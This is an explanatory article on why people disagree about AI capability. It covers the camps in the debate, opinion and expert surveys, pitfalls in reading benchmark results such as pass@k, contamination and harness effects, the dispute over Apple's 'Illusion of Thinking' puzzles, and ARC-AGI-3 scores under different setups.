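# Disagreements about AI capability and the standards for judging technical evidence

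## Who disagrees about AI capability, and about what

Computer scientists, economists, philosophers, journalists and investors who closely follow artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what current systems can do, how fast they are improving and what will follow from it. They also disagree about which tests count as evidence, and whether a person needs technical training, or regular use of the newest systems, before judging these questions.

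Most of the argument today concerns language models. A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. A chatbot writes by choosing a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Developers train the program by running it on enormous quantities of text and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Further training rewards answers that people prefer or that a checker can confirm. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, but it can still get new information from a document or a search engine, and it may do much better with good tools and more time.

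A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. An agent is an AI model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. To fix a faulty program, for example, it reads the files, changes them, runs the tests and tries again. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. Capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, such as a given test setup, number of attempts and budget. Performance is what it did on one occasion or test.

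### Four questions

People in this dispute tend to mix up four questions: what AI systems can do now, how fast they are improving, how they change society, and whether anyone should build them, or build them this fast. A repeatable test can show whether a system can do a given task, but measuring the pace of improvement takes a series of results over time, and measuring the effects on society takes figures on things like employment and output. Measurement alone cannot answer whether to build these systems, because that also depends on what people value and which risks they accept.

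Two people can seem to disagree about AI capability when one is talking about capability and the other about consequences. Suppose Ana, a hospital manager, says that an AI wrote the hospital's new rota program in an afternoon, when the contractor wanted three weeks. Ben, another manager, says this is nonsense, because they've had the AI for a year and the waiting list hasn't moved. Ana concludes that Ben has never tried it, and Ben concludes that Ana has fallen for the advertising. But her claim about the program and his about the waiting list can both be true. To contradict her, Ben would have to point to a fault in the program, such as assigning one nurse to two wards.

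Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has rated AI's capability highly while expecting its consequences to be modest. In October 2025 Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, described an interview in which Karpathy called the coding agents of the day "extremely impressive" but said he thought the industry was overpredicting and should speak of a decade of agents rather than a year. Karpathy also expected AI to blend into the economy's ordinary growth, as he thinks computers and the iPhone did.

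### The camps

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) sort the participants by what they expect AI to do to society. "Transformationalists" think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Fisher and Severini define loosely as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks, is coming and will change society profoundly. "Skeptics" doubt that AI can or will meet these expectations. Fisher and Severini leave aside whether the change would be welcome.

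Each camp has a strong and a weak variant. Strong transformationalists hold that the change is inevitable. Their model is the 1993 argument of Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, which relies on three mechanisms: technology keeps accelerating, machines that improve machines set off an "intelligence explosion", and competitors who stand to gain from getting there first will not hold back. Weak transformationalists call the change likely. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made it conditional on present trends continuing and superintelligence being technically feasible, and he thought both conditions would probably hold.

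Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but dispute the result. For example, the forecaster Theodore Modis fits S-shaped curves where the inventor Ray Kurzweil fits exponential ones. Strong skeptics reject long-range forecasting itself, as the philosopher Margaret Boden does, and the economist Daron Acemoglu refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years out. Strong transformationalists are sure of the outcome, while skeptics like Boden and Acemoglu deny that anybody is in a position to be sure.

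Behind the camps Fisher and Severini see three questions that, in their view, science cannot settle:

- Is non-biological intelligence possible, and would we know it if we had it? The philosopher John Searle thought intelligence a product of biology, which would rule it out.
- Over what span of time do technological predictions make sense? Acemoglu stops at a decade. Kurzweil draws a curve that starts at the Big Bang.
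- Does innovation speed up, hold steady or stall? Fisher and Severini compare the growth of innovations (I) with the growth of bottlenecks (B), the obstacles that hold up further innovation. If B > I the result is stagnation, and if B = I a steady state. If B < I, each innovation makes the next one cheaper and growth runs away.

They conclude from this that the burden of argument falls on anyone who says AGI is on the horizon. Such a person must hold that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that history will go on working much as it has, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. A strong transformationalist must be certain of all three. This argument is strong against Kurzweil but much weaker against someone who says that a particular model can write a particular kind of program, since that claim rests on none of these premises. A forecast for the next two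 years hardly needs a theory of history either. Some of the skeptical arguments that Fisher and Severini collect can also be tested. Acemoglu wrote in 2024 that learning from humans "will not lead to better than human performance", which a single clear result could refute.

Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education and considers himself a skeptic, classified only skeptics, grouping them by their reasons. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (Riley, 2024) responds to the journalist Casey Newton, who had divided AI skeptics into just two camps, those who think AI is "real and dangerous" and those who think it is fake and bad. Riley identified nine groups, the last consisting of one man, and warned repeatedly that he was describing the movement only as he perceived it.

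| Group, with some of the people Riley names | Main claim | Question it mostly answers (not in Riley's list) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists (Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet) | Language models match patterns well but are weak at reasoning, abstraction and new problems | Capability |
| Neuroscientists and linguists (Ev Fedorenko, Tom McCoy) | The way models process language limits them predictably; fluent text does not amount to understanding | Capability |
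| Skeptics of AI art and literature (Ted Chiang, Jane Rosenzweig) | Art expresses something essential to being human, and imitation may damage the culture | Consequences |
| Education skeptics (Audrey Watters, Dan Meyer) | Educational technology overpromises, and AI tempts students to skip the thinking | Consequences |
| Sociocultural scholars (Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender) | AI continues a history of technology as a tool of oppression, and it is not inevitable | Consequences, building |
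| "Neo-Luddites" (Ed Zitron, Brian Merchant) | The business model is bad and so is the effect on labour | Consequences, building |
| "The Princeton School" (Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor) | AI is powerful and often useful but will not kill everyone; regulate it on evidence | Consequences |
| Technical skeptics (Simon Willison, Colin Fraser) | The abilities and failures of models deserve close study | Capability |
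| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Scientific, economic and social criticism together | Several |

For each group except Marcus, Riley asked whether its members think that AI is fake or that it "sucks". He answered "kind of" for the neo-Luddites and no for the other seven. Willison (2024), whom Riley placed among the technical skeptics, wrote that the description of that group "sounds right to me". Riley's list is from December 2024, though, and the scientists on it had in mind the weaknesses of that year's models.

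Axios' *The three realities of AI*, published in April 2026, offers a coarser division into power users, who run agents around the clock; doubters, who still think of AI as glitchy chatbots; and resisters, who understand AI, think they know where it is going and want no part of it. Axios sorts people largely by use, whereas Riley sorts them by their reasons. Axios' description of the doubters implies that they doubt because they do not use the AI tools available, an explanation Karpathy also gives. This may fit many casual users, but it does not fit Willison, who was still publishing experiments with current models in November 2026.

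The resisters are hard to label because they believe much the same about capability as the power users do but want the opposite done about it. At a conference in Berkeley in 2025, Lee of Understanding AI met people he calls "AGI-pilled", among them Nate Soares, who believes that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. In September 2026, Chivers reported in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* that a researcher had quit Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, over the "civilizational stakes" of the rush to superintelligence, a concern that assumes AI will become very capable.

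An enthusiast here is anyone who thinks AI capability is high and rising fast, whether they welcome this or fear it. "Enthusiast" is an odd word for Soares, but sorting people by hope and fear would be worse. It would group him with Zitron, who expects OpenAI to collapse because its products cannot earn back what they cost to run, and the two agree on almost nothing about the technology. The people in Newton's "real and dangerous" camp are also enthusiasts in this sense, though he called their view a kind of skepticism. A skeptic is someone who doubts claims about present capability, its rate of growth or its consequences, and it always matters which of these they doubt.

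### Where the arguments part

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first posted in December 2025 and revised the following September, tries to measure how much of the disagreement about AI is about facts and how much is about values. It uses episodes 1 to 493 of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview series with many guests from AI, covering April 2018 to March 2026. The researchers summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two language models separately broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third compared the two versions and produced the final one, which gave 1,943 conclusions in total. Every premise received one of five labels: factual (what is the case now), forecast (what will be), causal (what leads to what), evaluative (what is good or bad) or definitional (what a word covers).

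The researchers then paired every optimistic argument on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. They used the models to check whether one person could hold both conclusions and, if not, to find the premises that clashed. They called a clash a "root" if it did not depend on another clash. On human extinction and similar risks, the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of 9,182 pairs. The figure was 37% on jobs and 26% on AI's effect on human relationships, so most pairs on those two topics, like Ana and Ben, had compatible conclusions.

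In the debate on existential risk, causal premises made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7%, present facts 19.0%, and evaluations 11.1%. Present facts made up about half as large a share of the roots as of the premises the speakers used. In the debate on jobs, forecasts made up 47.8% of the roots and evaluations 6.7%. Evaluations clashed more often than their share of premises would predict only in the debate about relationships, where the sample was too small for the excess to be statistically significant.

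The disagreement between Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, is one example. LeCun argued that catastrophic risks are overstated because new technologies have always led to countermeasures, advances spread too quickly for one actor to keep a decisive lead, and a personal AI assistant could block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that it would require enormously complex software to run without bugs for a century or more, with no second try after an extinction. According to Koçak and colleagues, both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on the present state of the technology, but they disagree about whether capability will grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up (a forecast), whether many well-behaved AIs could make a failure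 recoverable (a causal claim), and whether the record of past countermeasures applies to disasters that nobody survives.

The study has limits. It covers only the guests of one podcast, and it records what they said, which may differ from why they believe it. For 76% of the conclusions, the models inferred at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which is reassuring, but deciding which of several clashes is the root is harder than extracting an argument. The paired arguments can also be years apart, long enough for the facts about AI to change. On jobs, for example, the study sets Sam Altman in episode 367 against the investor Ray Dalio in episode 54.

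The study is also hard to apply to the dispute over capability because it sorts people by optimism, which can put a skeptic and an enthusiast on the same side. Ten of the optimistic arguments on existential risk relied on there being no credible near-term path to superintelligence, while others accepted that AI could be powerful but trusted its design. The low share of factual clashes is good evidence that these speakers seldom argued about the present state of affairs when they talked about risk, but weak evidence that they agree about what models can do.

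### What surveys of opinion measure

Polls of the public mostly concern AI's consequences and development. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults, taken on September 24–28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% said too slowly. The only other option, "about right", drew 27%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives figures from February that include the 16% who were not sure. In that poll, 63% said "too quickly", but only 19% said "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". The months between the polls may explain part of the difference, but some of the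 "about right" answers in the AP-NORC poll seem to have come from people without much of a view.

People who say AI is advancing "too fast" are both estimating its speed and judging it. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque, told Los Angeles Times reporters that AI "progresses fast on its own" and that the speed does not really bother her. She agrees with the majority that AI is advancing fast, but she would not answer "too fast" to the question about pace.

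Survey questions with different wordings measure different things. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, and 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, addresses AI development most directly. Respondents wanted development slowed, but very few wanted it stopped altogether. These results don't measure what respondents think a current model can do.

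AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asking in which year the chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, reaches 50%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues, received 2,052 answers and analysed 1,580. The forecast year moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey.

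Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the same survey asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later than for every task, although a machine that does every task better and more cheaply ought to be able to do every job. The surveyors do not know why the gap is so large. They also think the sample has too few people from the frontier companies, which publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the earlier shift to 2047 reflects real learning or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. The habit cannot fully explain the forecasts, since the 2016 answer was 45 years ahead, but the latest answer, 18 years ahead, is within that range.

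In a more recent and much smaller survey, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online on October 1–9, 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years, yet 52.4% thought that reaching it needs a fundamental breakthrough. Even a random sample of that size would give the 22.3% figure a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The survey does establish that published researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists, even when given the same definition.

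Experts are just as divided on how fast AI will progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, in the coming years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records.

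The median expert view doesn't settle the matter either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one edition of the test, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. The problems change between editions, so later scores could be lower.

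## What a success or a failure shows about capability

GPT-5.2's 33% result describes how it performed. A claim about capability also predicts what the system would do if run again under the same conditions. Enthusiasts and skeptics both make such claims on thin evidence, often a single screenshot of a brilliant or stupid answer.

People also confuse capability with reliability and with understanding. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed under the stated conditions. Understanding is harder to define, but people who say a system understands a task usually mean that it gets its answers for the right reasons, and so will also succeed on versions of the task that are new to it. In Narayanan and Mitchell's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public discussion from 2025, Mitchell says that "thinking" and "reasoning" are not scientific terms, and she is unsure whether it is meaningful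 to ask if models really think. A test can at least show whether a system also succeeds on new versions of a task.

### One success in ten tries

Suppose a system solves a task 30% of the time, and each try is independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who posts the successful transcript and writes "it can do this" is right, and so is someone who tries it once, gets nonsense and replies that it usually fails.

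A system with success rate p succeeds at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers call this probability pass@k, and it can make a system look far better than its accuracy on a single try does. Which of the two matters depends on how easily someone can recognise a right answer. A programmer with good automatic tests can run a coding agent ten times and keep the version that passes. A lawyer who receives ten briefs, seven of which cite invented cases, has to check all ten to find the other three.

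The 97% also depends on the tries being independent. If a system scores 30% on a hundred tasks because it always solves the same thirty and never the other seventy, extra tries won't improve its score. Checking whether this is the case requires repeated attempts at the same task.

A system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, completes a thousand-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. A very small error rate can therefore make a system look incapable of long tasks. For this reason, researchers who measure time horizons, the length of task a model can complete, also state a success rate.

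### How failures and successes mislead

A system that fails a test might have succeeded with better elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and settings that a tester uses to get a system to show what it can do. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) gives an example from long multiplication. Testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with only an ordinary prompt would have underrated it. When Raju and Netrapalli had Flash rewrite the numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit's place, it multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

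A failure may also come from the harness, the software around a model that passes it the task, returns its answers and controls its tools and memory. Earlier revisions of *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on how models apply rules that have exceptions, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 7 out of 11 on one group of problems at a low reasoning setting. The researchers took this as a sign that the model's accuracy depended on how much it reasoned. When they reran the same problems with full logging, GPT-5.4 got all 11 right, and none of their saved scripts could reproduce the old score. They withdrew the result and attributed it to a probable harness error. Outside a laboratory, the cause can be as simple as a free chatbot running a weaker model.

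A success can also be misleading, because the test items, or close variants of them, may have been in the model's training data. This is called contamination. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that models did worse on the 2025 edition of an American school mathematics contest than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better in 2025. Contamination is a plausible reason, since the 2024 problems had been on the web for longer.

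A subtler case comes from ARC-AGI, the ARC Prize Foundation's series of puzzle tests. The puzzles in the first two editions are coloured grids, which the foundation gives to language models as grids of numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's report on the third edition, describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt didn't mention ARC or include the code matching numbers to colours, yet the model used the correct code in its reasoning. This is good evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, though it doesn't show that the secret test puzzles were included. The foundation suspects that frontier models were trained, intentionally or not, on so many similar puzzles that the secret ones were hardly new to them.

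Luck can produce successes too. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) generally treats scores below 5% as noise, because a crude method will sometimes solve a puzzle by accident.

Once these explanations are ruled out, one success on a new problem whose answer nobody could guess shows that the system can do the task at least sometimes. A single failure doesn't show that it can't, because another prompt might have worked. Repeated failures are stronger evidence, especially when skilled people with a reason to succeed have tried many approaches, but a hundred failures with one prompt are weak evidence about a better prompt. Skeptics who write that a system cannot do a task should therefore state the conditions, and enthusiasts who write that it can should give a success rate.

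### The experimenter's regress

When a result is disputed, it can be hard to tell whether the test was sound. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, met this problem while studying the search for gravitational waves. From 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars in his laboratory were picking up such waves, but other groups built detectors and found nothing. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins described a circular problem. Physicists needed a good detector to find out whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, but they judged a detector by whether it gave the right result, which depended on whether the waves were there. Weber could blame the other groups' detectors, and they could reply that his bars were recording noise. Collins called this the experimenter's regress and argued that experiments alone could not end it.

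Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian of science, disagreed, arguing that Weber's critics had escaped the circle through ordinary checks. They fed artificial pulses into detectors to see which methods picked them up, and found mistakes in Weber's analysis. In one case Weber had reported signals that coincided with another laboratory's, but because of a time-zone mix-up, the two records were hours apart. A method that finds coincidences between unrelated stretches of data is faulty whether or not gravitational waves exist.

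The regress comes up in AI whenever people judge a test by its result. Someone convinced that language models cannot reason will think a test is well designed if the models fail it and contaminated if they pass. Someone convinced that they can reason will blame a failure on poor elicitation and accept a success as fair. Franklin's remedy also applies to AI, where it means looking for facts about the test that anyone can establish without knowing the score.

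### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published a study of reasoning models, language models trained to write out long working before they answer. Shojaee and colleagues distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks because of contamination, so they used four puzzles that they could make harder one notch at a time:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves.
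- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping forward. With n of each colour this takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each with and without long written reasoning, as well as OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move.

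On small puzzles the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium ones the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero or close to it, which the researchers called a collapse. They were surprised that the reasoning models wrote less working near the point of collapse, even with plenty of tokens left, and that supplying the full solution method in the prompt hardly helped. The Apple team suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

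Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, called it "truly embarrassing" that language models could not reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi, and thought the chance of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI was "truly remote". He conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but argued that people invented computers for exactly this kind of tedious work and that an AGI should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. Mirzadeh, one of the Hanoi study's two lead authors, told him that the important experiment was the one that supplied the method, because the model then only had to follow the steps.

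#### The objections

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days. Lawsen objected that the longest Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limit. At about ten tokens a move, the 32,767 moves for 15 disks need about 328,000 tokens, five times the limit. When he asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

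But output limits cannot explain the collapse itself. Most models were already failing by eight disks, which take only 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens. An early draft of Lawsen's comment assumed that models must rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the collapse. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. The corrected limit is 12 or 13 disks, and Lawsen switched to the weaker claim that models stop before reaching their limit.

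Some evidence supports this weaker claim. Lawrence Chan, of the AI testing organisation METR, reran the Hanoi test for *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). Chan reports that with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens, give the correct method, and then produce a wrong list of moves without working it out. This accounts well for the shrinking effort near the collapse.

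Lawsen's other main objection is that the Apple team scored models as failing on instances of the River Crossing puzzle that have no solution. With a boat for three, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs. Anyone can check this mathematical result, whatever they think of AI, so the regress does not apply to it.

Lawsen credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with writing most of the comment, and the news site The Decoder reported that he had meant the comment as a joke. Marcus dismissed it as error-ridden in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. It did contain errors, but its point about the boat was correct.

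#### The follow-ups

In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing instances with six or more pairs and the Hanoi instances with more than 12 disks, but defended the rest. With eight disks, they wrote, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, long before any output limit could matter. In River Crossing, the models they tested were already failing with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves. They also ran DeepSeek's R1 without the usual randomness in choosing tokens, and it still collapsed. Its success rate with eight disks fell from 18.2% with randomness to zero without it. The early mistakes are good evidence that output limits didn't cause the failures, but weaker evidence against Chan's explanation, because a model that writes a list of moves without working them out will also go wrong early.

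To test the output explanation, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). It still failed consistently from about eight disks, in ten trials at each size. Two copies taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without making progress. Gemini did much better on River Crossing, where the group used only solvable instances. It reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the puzzle that had defeated Apple's models, so that failure was specific to the models Apple tested. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few solutions exist.

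Raju and Netrapalli offer the most specific account of why accuracy collapses. They gave three models the Hanoi method and asked for the first c moves with ten disks, labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed just as in Apple's experiment. Their explanation is that a model handles each token with a slight error, that these errors build up over a long task, and that a wrong token appears once the total crosses a threshold. From this they derive the chance a of getting the whole answer right:

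a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of different ways to go wrong, and Γ and γ are the gamma function and its incomplete version. The curve stays near 1 for short tasks and then drops, so a collapse does not require a sudden loss of ability. The simpler assumption of independent errors fits the data badly. Across eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, the formula fitted well in almost every case. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because Pro switches methods as the numbers get longer, and it fitted again once the prompt imposed one method. Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models, but the data are public. A good fit does not prove the mechanism, but it does mean that a collapse of this shape can be explained without a "failure of reasoning".

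When small errors cause failure, catching them can help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, just over a million moves, without a mistake. The system used separate language model calls for each move, took votes until one answer led by a set margin, and discarded suspicious responses. The researchers divided the task into single moves, so the success is due to their design as well as the model.

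Apple's central observation held up. Reasoning models from the first half of 2025 broke down at around eight disks when writing out Hanoi moves without tools, even when they were given the method. The results on large River Crossing instances did not hold up, and the models' falling effort has an ordinary explanation. Apple only suggested that there were "fundamental barriers", and the later work points to a different but real weakness, unreliability over long stretches of exact work.

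### What the puzzles measure

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bar exams are a familiar example. In Narayanan and Mitchell, Narayanan says that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, and that courts have sanctioned lawyers who filed chatbot-written briefs with invented citations.

Critics made the same objection to Apple's puzzles. Lawsen asked whether the tests could "distinguish reasoning from typing". Every move in Hanoi follows from a simple rule, so a large puzzle takes many moves but no deep reasoning. Chan doubted that he could write out 1,023 moves without a slip, and said he would write a script instead, as the models do. He added that by the paper's logic, he too would lack generalizable reasoning. Blocks World had a separate flaw. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is very hard to find in general,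 but the checking program accepted any valid solution.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that they already knew the answers and wanted to study the process of reasoning. They compared a model that uses tools to a student who complains about doing integrals by hand because software can do them, when the teacher wants to see whether the student understands. They also asked how a model that cannot carry out steps reliably could be trusted to write complex code.

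The comparison with the student has some merit, since a program for Hanoi is easy to copy from memory. But a teacher checking for understanding would mark the method and forgive a slip, whereas Apple failed the whole answer for one wrong move. The argument about code is weaker, because the same models wrote correct programs for puzzles they could not work through by hand. The Hanoi test seems a fair measure of how long a model can keep up exact work unaided, which Marcus has good reasons to care about, but it is a poor measure of whether the model can find a method.

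### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The games have no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation behind the benchmark kept only games that at least two of them completed. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that somebody has solved each game. It is little evidence of how many games one person would solve.

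The score measures how efficiently the AI completes levels compared with a human. For each completed level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. By this formula, an AI that took 100 actions where the human took 10 would get 1% for that level. Testers stop a run at five times the human count, so a model that finished every level just inside this limit would score only about 4%. A model can therefore complete a fair number of levels and still get a low score.

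*ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the benchmark, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. A harness that outside researchers had built around a few of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another game. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that such a harness contains much of its designers' intelligence, and kept these scores off its official leaderboard.

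Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same games:

| Setup | What the model keeps between moves | GPT-6 Astra, best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | Only the notes it chooses to write | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long conversations compressed | 99.9% |

Even on the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting. In November 2026 a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

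OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", but that sentence doesn't name the setup. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, makes the opposite mistake by giving the model no credit for the score. The adapter used to get the score manages memory and does not play the games. Unlike the harness from March, it is a general feature of OpenAI's models and, according to ARC Prize, contains no strategy for these games.

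An enthusiast may infer that a model which keeps its own reasoning between moves can now learn unfamiliar games of this kind about as efficiently as the people who complete them. The enthusiast can also point out that the best score on the standard harness, which doesn't use the adapter, rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months. A skeptic may infer that a model left with only its own notes still falls well short, and that a bare "100%" leaves out something a buyer would want to know. Which setup is fairer depends on the comparison. A human player remembers the last move without writing it down, so the adapter seems closer to how people play, while the standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions.

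Neither score establishes AGI. ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is much more open-ended.

### Uneven capability

An employer can infer more from a person's exam result than the abilities the exam tests. Almost everyone who passes a bar exam can also read a calendar and notice when a client contradicts herself, so nobody tests for these abilities. This inference rests on long experience with how human abilities go together. Models learn differently, so testers have to find out which of their abilities go together.

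In Apple's puzzle tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 31-move Hanoi puzzle with five disks but failed the 11-move River Crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the training data included few of the larger River Crossing puzzles because they are rare on the web. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a more general explanation: reasoning models do well in fields where they have enough knowledge and where answers can be checked exactly, so that training can reward correct ones. Programming and mathematics meet both conditions, but much of what people find easy, such as judging whether a colleague is annoyed, can't be checked this way.

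*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on these tests, reports that how hard a task is for people does not predict how hard it is for AI. It gives the example of language models that scored above 90% in many subjects on a broad exam-style benchmark but under 20% on ARC-AGI-2. The survey treats such gaps as a sign that models rely on surface features, but the gaps alone don't show this, because a model may also fail an easy task for lack of relevant training or because of the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra has since closed this gap by scoring 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the figures in Mowshowitz, though that doesn't guarantee that models will succeed at the next task people find easy.

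Narayanan told Mitchell in 2025 that he tested each new chatbot by inviting it to play rock-paper-scissors and letting it go first. He then picked whatever beat its choice, won every round, and asked how he had done it. One typical answer was that he must be very good at reading robot minds. Almost none of the chatbots worked out that he had seen their move, though a child would. This failure showed a real gap in their abilities, but it didn't show how well they could write a program.

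## When a trend in AI performance may be extended

Narayanan played rock-paper-scissors with the chatbots of 2025, and a weakness of that kind may disappear within a year or last for ten. A single test can't settle which. People who need an answer usually turn to extrapolation, which means extending a past trend to predict values that nobody has observed yet. Their argument runs like this:

1. Some measure of AI performance has risen steadily for years.
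2. The causes of the rise are still at work.
3. No obstacle is near.
4. So the measure will keep rising at about the same rate.

Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion is only probable, because an unforeseen obstacle could arise. It also applies only to the measure. Concluding that AI in general will keep improving requires the further premise that the measure tracks the abilities in question, and much of the dispute is about that premise.

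The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a short version of the argument. An AI's intelligence seems to be proportional to its "effective compute", which is roughly its computing power adjusted for better methods. Developers are on track to add 1,000 to 10,000 times more effective compute by the end of the decade, so AI should improve by about as much as it did in the previous three years. The same page includes the obvious objection that this just extends a trend line.

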